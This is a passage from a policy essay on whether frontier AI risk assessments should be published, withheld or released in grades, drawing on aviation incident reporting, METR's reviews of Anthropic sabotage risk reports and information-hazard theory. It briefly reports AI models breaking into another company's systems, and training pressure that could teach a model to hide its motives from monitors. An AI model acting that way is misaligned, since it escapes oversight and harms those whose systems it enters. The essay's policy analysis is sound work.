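Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race between developers worse, but he changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard either way. He also favors openness as a way to stop a small group from using AGI to seize power over everyone else. Secrecy would make such a seizure easier even if the group's technical judgments were perfect.

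The figure of 10 to 1,000 is a guess about effort, and the number of errors found would surely grow more slowly than the effort. Much of the extra effort would also come from researchers who could use the models themselves. Someone with only the document can spot a bad inference or a missing threat scenario, but probably not a test the developer ran badly. When METR questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, its reviewers had read a private version of the report. Their challenge is therefore good evidence that outsiders catch problems, but weaker evidence that the general public would.

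More outside checking would still be valuable because there is so little of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims for AI systems rest entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This is an overstatement, since the British government also tests AI systems, but in the United States the main exception is a federal unit that has almost stopped publishing.

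### Preparedness

Hospitals, utilities and software maintainers can defend themselves only against dangers they know about. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made this argument in the June letter that his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He wrote that CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek let developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The example is real, but it is an easy one for an American senator to use because publishing a Chinese model's flaws does not hurt American companies.

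De Mooy cites the US export controls that took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for nineteen days in June. Customers found out without warning that officials could switch off a supplier they relied on. A hospital or bank that had known the criteria could have arranged a substitute. Cato adds that when a customer's system fails, published test results would help the customer work out whether the fault was in the model or in their own setup.

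Under this argument, how much a company should publish depends on who has to act. In the Heron case, only the manufacturer can patch the valve controller, so the company should tell the manufacturer privately and say nothing about the flaw in public until the patch exists. But the United States alone has tens of thousands of water plants, too many to brief in confidence and expect no leaks. The company could publicly warn them that models can now take over plants like theirs, and advise them to disconnect what they can from the internet, without mentioning the valve. The record of past warnings offers some evidence on whether people act on them.

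### What the advocates would still keep secret

De Mooy and Cato roughly agree on what a government may withhold. De Mooy would let the government classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Cato would withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no excuse for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for testing one. Both object mainly to secret rules and outcomes, so a government could meet most of their demands without publishing test transcripts.

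Budd asks for nearly the reverse. The letter says CAISI should publish research findings "to the extent possible", whereas De Mooy would sometimes let the government classify them. It doesn't object to the classified benchmarks, and it praises the NSA's expertise. But "to the extent possible" leaves officials to decide what is possible, so they could publish almost nothing and say that they had complied.

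The Center for American Progress cares most about what happens when the government restricts a model. It accepts that a president may need temporary power to do so, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself a veto. Kokotajlo asks for the most, from both companies and the government. A few pages of rules and a yearly table could satisfy Cato and De Mooy, but Kokotajlo wants the safety argument itself made public, along with the test scores of models that no customer has used.

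### Whether the public could understand the reports

A sceptic might accept all of this and still doubt that publishing would do any good, because hardly anyone can interpret a long technical report about a model's behaviour, and those who try may misread it. Rawls's standard gives this objection some support. Under it, a rule counts as public only if people can work out what it demands, so a company doesn't explain itself by posting 200 pages that readers can't understand.

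The usual reply is that most people don't need to read the reports, because others read them on their behalf. Few car buyers study crash-test data, but journalists and consumer groups do, and buyers look at the ratings. For AI, the readers would include reporters, academic scientists and insurers. An insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks has a financial reason to read the reports, and can respond to a finding by raising premiums or adding a condition of cover, which a hospital manager will understand at once. Reporters have already picked the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters out of its August 2026 report, and people can understand that lapse without knowing how a filter works.

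This reply works well for rules and outcomes, many of which need little interpretation. Any voter can use a sentence like "The government held this model back for three weeks because of its hacking ability." The reply is weaker for technical findings. Reporters tend to pick the most striking item, which may not be the most important. Insurers will look hardest at the losses they have to pay for, which leave out much of the harm in a true catastrophe. Scientists are the best placed to judge the evidence, but they can judge only what the company has left in, and that may be too little after heavy redaction. For the missing passages, the public has to rely on someone who has read the full text.

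## The case for withholding by default

People who favour withholding by default would withhold each part of an assessment unless someone shows that it is safe to publish. They start from the fact that an official can release a withheld test result later, but nobody can take a result back once it has spread online. A wrong decision to withhold is therefore easier to repair than a wrong decision to publish, provided the delay itself does no harm.

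US officials have moved towards withholding assessments by default without defending this position at length in public. The best case for it therefore has to draw on the brief reasons they have given, the text of Executive Order 14409 and what their critics concede.

Findings withheld from the public can still be shared with people who can fix the problem. Executive Order 14409 also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. The order directs the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. In the Heron case, the company could report the valve flaw to the clearinghouse, and a water plant would receive the patch without hearing of Heron. This answers the preparedness argument well wherever a patch exists, but it doesn't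 help a hospital decide whether to buy the model.

### Attackers, rivals and frank analysts

Attackers can use findings about a model's dangerous abilities to decide what to try. Even some critics of the government's secrecy accept withholding details of the tests themselves. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, objects to the classified threshold but thinks confidential testing is defensible, because people would game a benchmark almost immediately if they could see its prompts, attack methods or scoring rules.

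An assessment may also reveal to rivals how far ahead a company or country is. One stated aim of the order is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". In the same letter that asked for more publication, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) acknowledged the risk that adversaries would steal the technology.

Analysts may also write more frankly when they don't expect publication. In an unpublished assessment, a tester can write "we don't know why the model did this" without worrying about how it would look in a headline.

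These arguments mostly concern technical findings, and De Mooy and Cato would let the government withhold many of those anyway. Anyone who wants to keep rules and outcomes secret as well needs to explain why facts that seem harmless are dangerous.

### The mosaic argument

Under the mosaic theory in US secrecy law, a government may withhold a fact that is harmless alone if an adversary could combine it with others to work out something harmful. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, its research programme on controlling human behaviour. A university's name reveals little by itself, but the Court accepted that someone who knew the field could use it to identify individual researchers, whom the law protected as intelligence sources. The US rules on classification likewise let officials classify a collection of unclassified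 items if together they reveal something new.

The argument is strong for AI. Suppose the government published its threshold for a covered model, the ability to take over a water plant without human help, and also published a list of covered models that included Heron. Neither document would contain a test result, but anyone who read both would know that Heron could take over a water plant on its own. A government that wants to hide that finding can publish a detailed threshold or a list of the models that crossed it, but not both.

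The timing of a notice can also give away a secret. De Mooy wants prompt public notice whenever the government restricts a model. If a notice about Heron came out in the same week as an urgent patch for a valve controller, an attacker might connect the two and look for plants that hadn't installed the patch. De Mooy's yearly totals would be much safer, because most plants would have had time to install the patch.

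The mosaic argument has no obvious limit, because almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, and the person asking for it can't show otherwise without knowing the other parts. Officials who use it should therefore have to say, at least to a judge in private, which facts they fear someone will combine and what the combination would reveal. They could probably do this for a precise hacking threshold, but it is harder to see what an adversary would learn from the maximum length of a review or the procedure for appealing one.

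### Cooperation that depends on confidentiality

The remaining argument is that companies will share more information if they trust the government to keep it private. A company that expected its worst test result to become public might show officials as little as possible. This matters a great deal in the United States because the order disclaims any licensing requirement, so under the framework the government sees only what companies choose to show it. In return, the order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure terms.

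The best evidence for this argument comes from aviation. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction from air traffic control, started to descend and barely missed the mountain, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. That airline warned only its own crews.

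In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting incidents. Most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that they didn't trust the FAA, partly because participants in an earlier study of near-collisions believed that it had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971, but abandoned it because the number of reports fell sharply after the FAA withdrew the immunity it had promised to people who reported.

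The FAA then turned to NASA as an "honest broker", and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Reports rose about tenfold when it took over, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites. But the main aviation organisations agreed to support the scheme at the same time, so the rise can't be credited to confidentiality alone. The collapse of the near-miss scheme is better evidence, because the drop in reports followed the loss of a specific protection.

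### How the aviation system works

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else can report hazards and mistakes to NASA, including their own mistakes. The form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the sender to clarify details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it as proof that the person reported. It keeps no copy of the strip, deletes anything else that might identify the people involved, and eventually destroys the original report. NASA's analysts can't also work for the FAA or an airline.

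The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the sender gets in return. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
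- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System does not protect reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

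Much of what the reports contain becomes public. NASA removes identifying details and puts reports, including the senders' own accounts, into an online database that anyone can search. It also publishes studies and a monthly newsletter, and sends alerts to whoever can fix a problem. In one early case, two pilots separately reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them to fly at 3,500 feet in places where that might not clear the terrain. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. The reporting system's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the system's reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight.

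By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It received about 400 a month in its first years.

### Disputes and limits in aviation

In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to end the immunity. A single report then protected everyone involved in an incident, and Bond complained that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond said. A congressman who studied the figures replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't, or couldn't, check with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

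Under the compromise, NASA would still hide the names, but only a person who had filed a report could escape a penalty, and a previous violation would remove that protection. Eisenbraun, writing soon afterwards, worried that reports might decline or change in character. The number of reports has since grown enormously, though this must be partly due to more flights and online forms. People seem willing to keep reporting without complete immunity as long as they trust the promise of anonymity.

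The system has other weaknesses. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. Fewer than 20% of them enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so the system works only if someone with authority acts on its findings.

In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the agency's findings on the crash in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Before the crash, ASRS and several similar systems held reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. Pilots had filed 85 such reports in one of these systems in under five years, or about 1.5 a month. Radar data showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500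 feet of planes 5.6 times a month. The two counts don't measure exactly the same thing, but the pilots' reports probably missed most of the close calls.

The FAA had enough reports to see the danger anyway. The NTSB's finding of probable cause for the crash included the agency's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations. Confidentiality can encourage people to report dangers, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the reports. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* sets out conditions for such schemes to work and treats voluntary reports as a complement to mandatory reporting and monitoring.

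### What is different about AI

Removing names from reports works in aviation because so many people fly and maintain planes. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If an official reported that an unnamed developer's model had taken over 7 of 20 simulated water plants, rivals could probably guess the developer, and the details that made the report useful would narrow the guess further. A scheme for individual employees of AI companies would be closer to the one in aviation, because there are thousands of them, though an unusual incident might still point to a small team.

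The order also reverses aviation's approach to secrecy. NASA keeps the regulator from learning who filed a report but lets the public read what happened. Under the order, the company shows its model to the government, and the public need not learn anything. A company might well want protection from rivals, thieves and journalists, but it doesn't get the protection pilots valued most, from the authority that could punish them.

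That matters because the US government has so much power over these companies. Tillipman points out that it is their largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. An agency could favour suppliers that take part in the testing, or be wary of a model the government has marked as risky. A company might therefore have more to lose by admitting a fault to officials than by admitting it publicly. NASA could be a neutral intermediary because it had no such power over pilots. CAISI, which sat in a standards agency, was the nearest equivalent for AI, but its staff have since been drawn towards the White House.

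The government's buying power also gives companies a reason to cooperate even without a promise of secrecy. OpenAI said within days of the order that it would comply, which Tillipman attributes partly to the company's interest in federal contracts.

The commercial stakes are larger too. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order came on the day Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a stock market listing. A company about to sell shares has good reason to want its bad test results kept private, although prospective investors would reasonably want to see them.

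Evidence from AI testing gives the argument mixed support. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, and five leading companies had announced agreements with it. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing the results, which fits the argument. But UK AISI publishes findings on named American models, and their developers still work with it. Developers might give UK AISI more access if it published nothing, but outsiders cannot check this.

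Aviation's confidentiality rules are public, so they don't support keeping such rules secret. Any pilot can look up exactly what NASA will withhold and when the FAA will waive a penalty, and would find it hard to trust those promises otherwise. The White House has not made its AI framework public, although *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. A smaller developer that hasn't read the framework can't know what the government would do with the developer's secrets.

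### Protection from embarrassment

Secrecy also spares officials and companies embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell when that is the real reason for it. NIST's unpublished red-teaming report is a likely case, since Wired's sources gave a political motive for holding it back. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that investigators of the Washington collision heard that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". Eisenbraun records that in 1979 critics accused the FAA of trying to weaken ASRS because the system's findings might cast doubt on FAA policy. One NASA report had already contradicted the FAA's projections about near-collisions.

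With AI, officials would be most tempted to withhold an assessment after something went wrong. If the government had let a company release Heron and somebody then used it to attack a water plant, the assessment would show what officials had known beforehand. They could cite national security to keep the assessment secret, and might even believe they were right to.

Supporters of withholding can accept all of this and still reply that the remedy for self-serving secrecy is to show the documents to someone independent with clearance, not to everyone. They usually have in mind inspectors general, closed hearings and fixed declassification dates. The order provides for none of these, but American law already has a general version of each.

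The NSA and the Commerce Department each have an inspector general, an official who audits the agency from inside and has legal access to its records. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency had applied its threshold equally to competing companies, then publish the conclusion without the classified evidence. But inspectors general are hard to rely on if the president can remove them at will, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

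If a majority wants to, congressional committees can take classified evidence in private and issue subpoenas. The order doesn't require anyone to report to them, though officials may have briefed some members privately. But a member who hears something alarming in a closed hearing can't repeat it to voters, who have to judge the member's vote without knowing the reason for it.

Courts offer another check. A judge in a Freedom of Information Act case can read the disputed records privately, and could do so in the suit over the White House framework. A company that objects to the NSA's designation of its model has less recourse, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Tillipman thinks a company could challenge the visible terms of a federal contract, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them.

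These checks apply mainly to the government's own assessments. Inspectors general have no broad power to inspect an AI company's internal risk assessments, and no federal law requires the company to give them to Congress. The nearest equivalent is in Europe, where companies give the AI Office their Model Reports almost unredacted.

General law also provides for declassification dates, but they come too late for AI. US officials normally have to set a date or event for declassifying a document, and most historically valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years. By then, a 2026 model will be of only historical interest. Supporters of withholding could do much better by proposing to release information once it is no longer dangerous. The government could publish the valve flaw once the plants had installed the patch, and keep the wording in Annex B secret as long as it worked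 on any model in use.

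## The case for publishing in grades

Advocates of publishing would keep some technical findings secret, and supporters of withholding can accept releasing those findings once they are harmless. People who favour publishing in grades build on this overlap. They would decide who sees each part of an assessment, in how much detail and when.

### Deciding in public what to keep secret

The principle behind this position comes from *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, but citizens would also want some policies that work only if the details are secret. Thompson argues that officials may keep such details secret, provided that they make that decision in public, where citizens can challenge it. A city council, for example, can openly debate whether the police should use unmarked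 cars without publishing the number plates.

This is more demanding than Kant's hypothetical test, because officials must actually defend the policy in public. The classified benchmarks in Executive Order 14409 partly meet this standard, because anyone could read in the order that the process would be classified, although the president decided this without a vote in Congress. The secrecy of the White House testing framework falls further short, because officials set out their legal grounds for it only after Protect Democracy sued. California comes closer, because its legislature voted on the grounds on which a company may redact information.

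Officials can misapply a public rule about secrecy, because voters who approve of the rule can't check whether it justifies withholding a particular passage. Graded disclosure therefore needs safe ways to release part of an assessment, and usually someone to check what remains hidden.

### Ways to release part of an assessment

The simplest method is to choose how much detail to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, distinguishes four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a company. For the imaginary Heron model, they might look like this:

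- No information: the public doesn't learn that a review took place.
- A statement that the review occurred: the evaluators name the company and give the purpose and dates of the review, but no findings.
- A summary report: the evaluators say that Heron could take over some simulated water plants and that a new filter blocks most attempts. They also describe their access, the limits of their work and their recommendations.
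- A detailed report: the evaluators add their methods, evidence and open questions. The figures of 7 in 20 and 98% could appear here, without the valve flaw, the wording in Annex B or the training method in Annex C.

A bare statement that a company agreed to a review can do harm, because people may assume the company passed. The GovAI paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. These take longer to prepare and give the company and the evaluators more to argue about.

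Another method is to publish a threshold and keep the tests behind it classified, as in De Mooy's example of encryption exports. In the 1990s, an American software company knew that it could export most products with 40-bit keys fairly easily and that products with longer keys were harder to export. But a foreign reader could guess from this limit that the NSA could break keys of the length it let companies export. A published threshold for AI models would probably leak a little information in the same way, and a government could limit the leak by naming a kind of capability instead of a precise task.

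Evaluators can also pool their results or remove the names. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes how capabilities and safeguards have changed across many models without attaching the results to named ones. If testers get past the safeguards of every model they try, the public can learn that without a list of models. But such results are little help to a hospital that has to choose between two suppliers, and they conceal which company did worst. UK AISI also publishes evaluations of named models, so a patient reader might match some of the anonymous results to their developers.

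Central banks have used delayed publication for decades. The US Federal Reserve announces interest-rate decisions the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. Speculators can't trade on a transcript that old, but historians and politicians can still judge the officials who spoke. Five years would be far too long for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A delay long enough to make a finding harmless may leave the public with an accurate account of a model that nobody uses any more. That account would still help people judge the developer's honesty, but not decide whether to buy its current product.

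Brundage and colleagues also propose telling readers how far they can rely on a review whose evidence they can't see. They think transparency alone can't produce justified trust, because many details of a company's safety work are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Private auditors would examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion with an AI Assurance Level from 1 to 4. At level 1, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

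They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies, and admit that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text. If an auditor agreed at level 1 that the risk from Heron was low, readers would know that the auditor had taken much of the company's account of its filter on trust. But people will probably mistake the level, which measures how thoroughly the auditors looked, for a measure of how safe the model is.

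### How an outside reviewer checks redactions

Anthropic has the most detailed published procedure for having outsiders check its redactions. Under its policy in force since July 2026, employees are the first check. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted risk report, so many people could notice and complain if the public version left out something important.

Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer when a report is "significantly redacted", in the sense described earlier, and covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate AI research to the degree set out in the policy. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, and it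 can approve or reject the reviewer.

The requirement for outside review is narrower than it looks. If Anthropic judged that its models fell short of the research threshold, it could redact a report heavily without an outside review, unless the trust asked for one. Even then, the policy allows the review to be private.

When a full review takes place, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic may omit from the reviewer's copy only what the law requires it to withhold or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It can't remove a passage just because the passage is sensitive or might leak.

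The reviewer then judges the redactions by four criteria. Anthropic had set the same criteria for a trial run described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

- Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons that the company gave in public?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
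- Materiality: does any redacted passage bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

Materiality is probably the most useful of these to an outsider. A company might have a good commercial reason to hide a number on which the whole safety argument depends, and readers would want to know that the argument depends on it even if they could never see the number.

Something like this happened in the trial. Anthropic had redacted its estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR relied on this estimate, and on some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, to judge what the models could do. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden information. The final report says Anthropic shared an estimate with METR but doesn't give it, and METR thought this appropriate. Readers learned where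 the argument relied on hidden evidence and that an outsider had seen it, but they still couldn't check the evidence themselves.

### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

The procedure was more settled by the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the full report, including the five redacted passages. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety.

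METR broadly accepted these reasons. One of the four commercial passages contained no intellectual property, but METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR would have preferred Anthropic to attribute the remaining redaction to "public safety and operational security reasons". It found that publishing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. METR concluded that the risk was very low despite weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning, and the redacted text had little influence on that conclusion.

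This is good evidence that the five redactions hid nothing decisive, but weaker evidence about everything else Anthropic knew. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers led it to drop or soften objections. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have put those answers in the report, but it did disclose some of them, including that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A reviewer can therefore give the public new information as well as vouch for information that stays private.

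METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's February edition, shows the limits of checking redactions more clearly. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in that section. Yet the section's argument depended substantially on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR saw some of this evidence but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Checking redactions covers only passages removed from a draft, so an author who expects an argument about redactions could avoid it by never including the awkward material.

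### Private reports for four companies

METR used a different arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the project, says that in this pilot METR had technical access to each company's models, reviewed non-public information and wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement.

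*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that METR could publish the report without the companies' approval. A company could therefore withhold the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, but it couldn't remove the conclusion. This arrangement seems reasonable because each company gets a full account of its own weaknesses, and the public gets an independent judgment of the industry that no single company can suppress.

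The public report is weaker at marking omissions. METR noted that it had removed some supporting context without indicating each omission, whereas Anthropic marks every redaction in its own reports. If one of METR's conclusions seems thinly supported, readers can't tell whether the evidence was weak or a company had refused to release it.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Under its policy, Anthropic selects its own reviewers after consulting the board and getting the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. The company calls these reviews an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures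 for them.

METR meets the financial conditions better than a commercial auditor would. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and tokens for running them. Donations fund METR, and it promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But a group that studies frontier models needs access to them, and a reviewer that made itself unwelcome might lose that access, which donations couldn't replace.

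There is no sign that this has made METR timid, since it has criticised Anthropic's arguments repeatedly and in detail. The danger is greater if reviews become a business, because a company could then shop around for an auditor that is lenient about redactions, and auditors would know this. To prevent it, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on the companies they audit. They would have a nonprofit body oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. These safeguards would take time to build, and few people are qualified to do the work. Rotating reviewers, for instance, makes them less likely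 to grow too friendly with a company, but each new reviewer has to learn its systems.

### Who has the last word

A reviewer who disagrees with a redaction can say so, but can't restore the passage. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in early 2026, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic veto publication of the review as well as remove sensitive information from it. Anthropic didn't use the veto. In response to Anthropic's check, METR made one change, rewording a minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR said it wanted companies to give up the general veto in future. Anthropic's July policy appears to do this for the reviews it covers, since it commits Anthropic to placing no restrictions on reviewers beyond those that protect confidential information.

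A company can also influence a review by responding to it. After METR showed Anthropic its draft review, Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, and METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones from its updated review. This is mostly good, because the report improved, but someone who read only the final versions would think the company had needed less correction than it did. METR published both reviews and listed the objections it had removed. METR (2026) recommends reading the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it.

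OpenAI kept wider redaction rights in the summer of 2026, when METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators could and did discuss how much the redactions mattered.

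*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving the company a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. The company could remove material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

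This rule is hard to apply because unfavourable findings are often commercially sensitive too. If Heron's filter worked badly, customters might leave, so the company could call that fact sensitive. Somebody has to decide which description applies. A judge in a Freedom of Information Act case can order an agency to release a passage, but no reviewer of an AI company's report has comparable power. Graded disclosure will therefore depend partly on companies' goodwill until a regulator or an agreed arbitrator can settle such disputes.

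### What readers can infer from the gaps

A marked gap gives information to every reader, including attackers. Suppose the Heron report says the model took over 7 of 20 plants, and the next sentence is marked as removed "for public safety". An attacker could reasonably guess that the plants share a flaw worth looking for. More precise labels, such as the one METR wanted for the Opus 4.6 report, would help honest readers but make such guesses easier. The company could instead replace the sentence with a vaguer one and note at the front of the report that it had done so. Attackers would then learn less, but other readers would no longer know which sentences to trust.

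The absence of a whole report can also be informative. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets a company block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. If other companies usually published their findings, many people would assume that the blocked ones were bad, so a company with good findings would have a reason to release them. This pressure works only if people know that a review has begun. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the company's reports while the work was still under way, which made it harder for Anthropic to use its veto without raising suspicion.

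Readers can't tell whether a company has left something out without marking the omission. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the August edition mildly reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer can test that presumption only by looking beyond the document. In the 2025 trial, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR learned more from its follow-up questions. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been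 negligible, and revised parts of its report.

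## Whether a published assessment helps attackers

People who favor withholding assessments by default mainly fear that attackers will learn something useful from them. Sometimes attackers could, but defenders read the same documents, so the effect of publishing depends on which side gains more from each part.

### How a true sentence can do harm

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted the harms that true information can do into more than thirty types. Four of them fit a risk assessment:

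- Data hazard: specific details create the risk, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the Heron report, the valve flaw and the wording in Annex B are data hazards.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough, even without details. Once people know that somebody has built a nuclear bomb, for example, they know that it can be done. The finding that Heron took over 7 of 20 simulated plants is an idea hazard.
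- Attention hazard: the facts are already public, but a publication points attackers to the most promising ones and saves them a long search.
- Enemy hazard: an enemy grows stronger by learning about our defences, like a burglar who finds out when we will be home. The filter training method in Annex C is an enemy hazard.

Attention hazard is a particular problem for risk assessments because they identify the worst dangers. Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. But he also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. The hazard also shrinks as a danger becomes well known. By late 2026, for example, few criminals would have needed a government report to learn that AI models can hack.

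Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. An official who calls a sentence an information hazard has therefore given a reason for caution, but hasn't shown that the sentence should stay secret.

### When defenders gain more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out how to weigh this for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had released in stages because it feared misuse.

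A publication most helps attackers who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. It gives little to those who would have found the information anyway, or who lack the skill and resources to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". A hostile state's best hackers might find the valve flaw themselves, and a teenager might not know what to do with it, but a moderately skilled criminal gang could gain a lot. A capable AI model probably widens the zone, because it can supply some of the skill that the teenager lacks.

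Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can distribute the remedy easily. Publications about software flaws generally meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Somebody else would probably have found the flaw anyway.

In biology, publication usually helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker can use a method for making a dangerous virus straight away, while a vaccine may take years to develop or never arrive. There is still no vaccine for HIV. Even a good vaccine has to be given to a very large number of people. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example from 2003, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks that could be fully fixed only by replacing the locks.

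Some computer systems, like those locks, take longer to fix than a web browser. Utilities tend to update industrial equipment slowly, so a plant could remain vulnerable long after a patch for Heron's valve controller was released.

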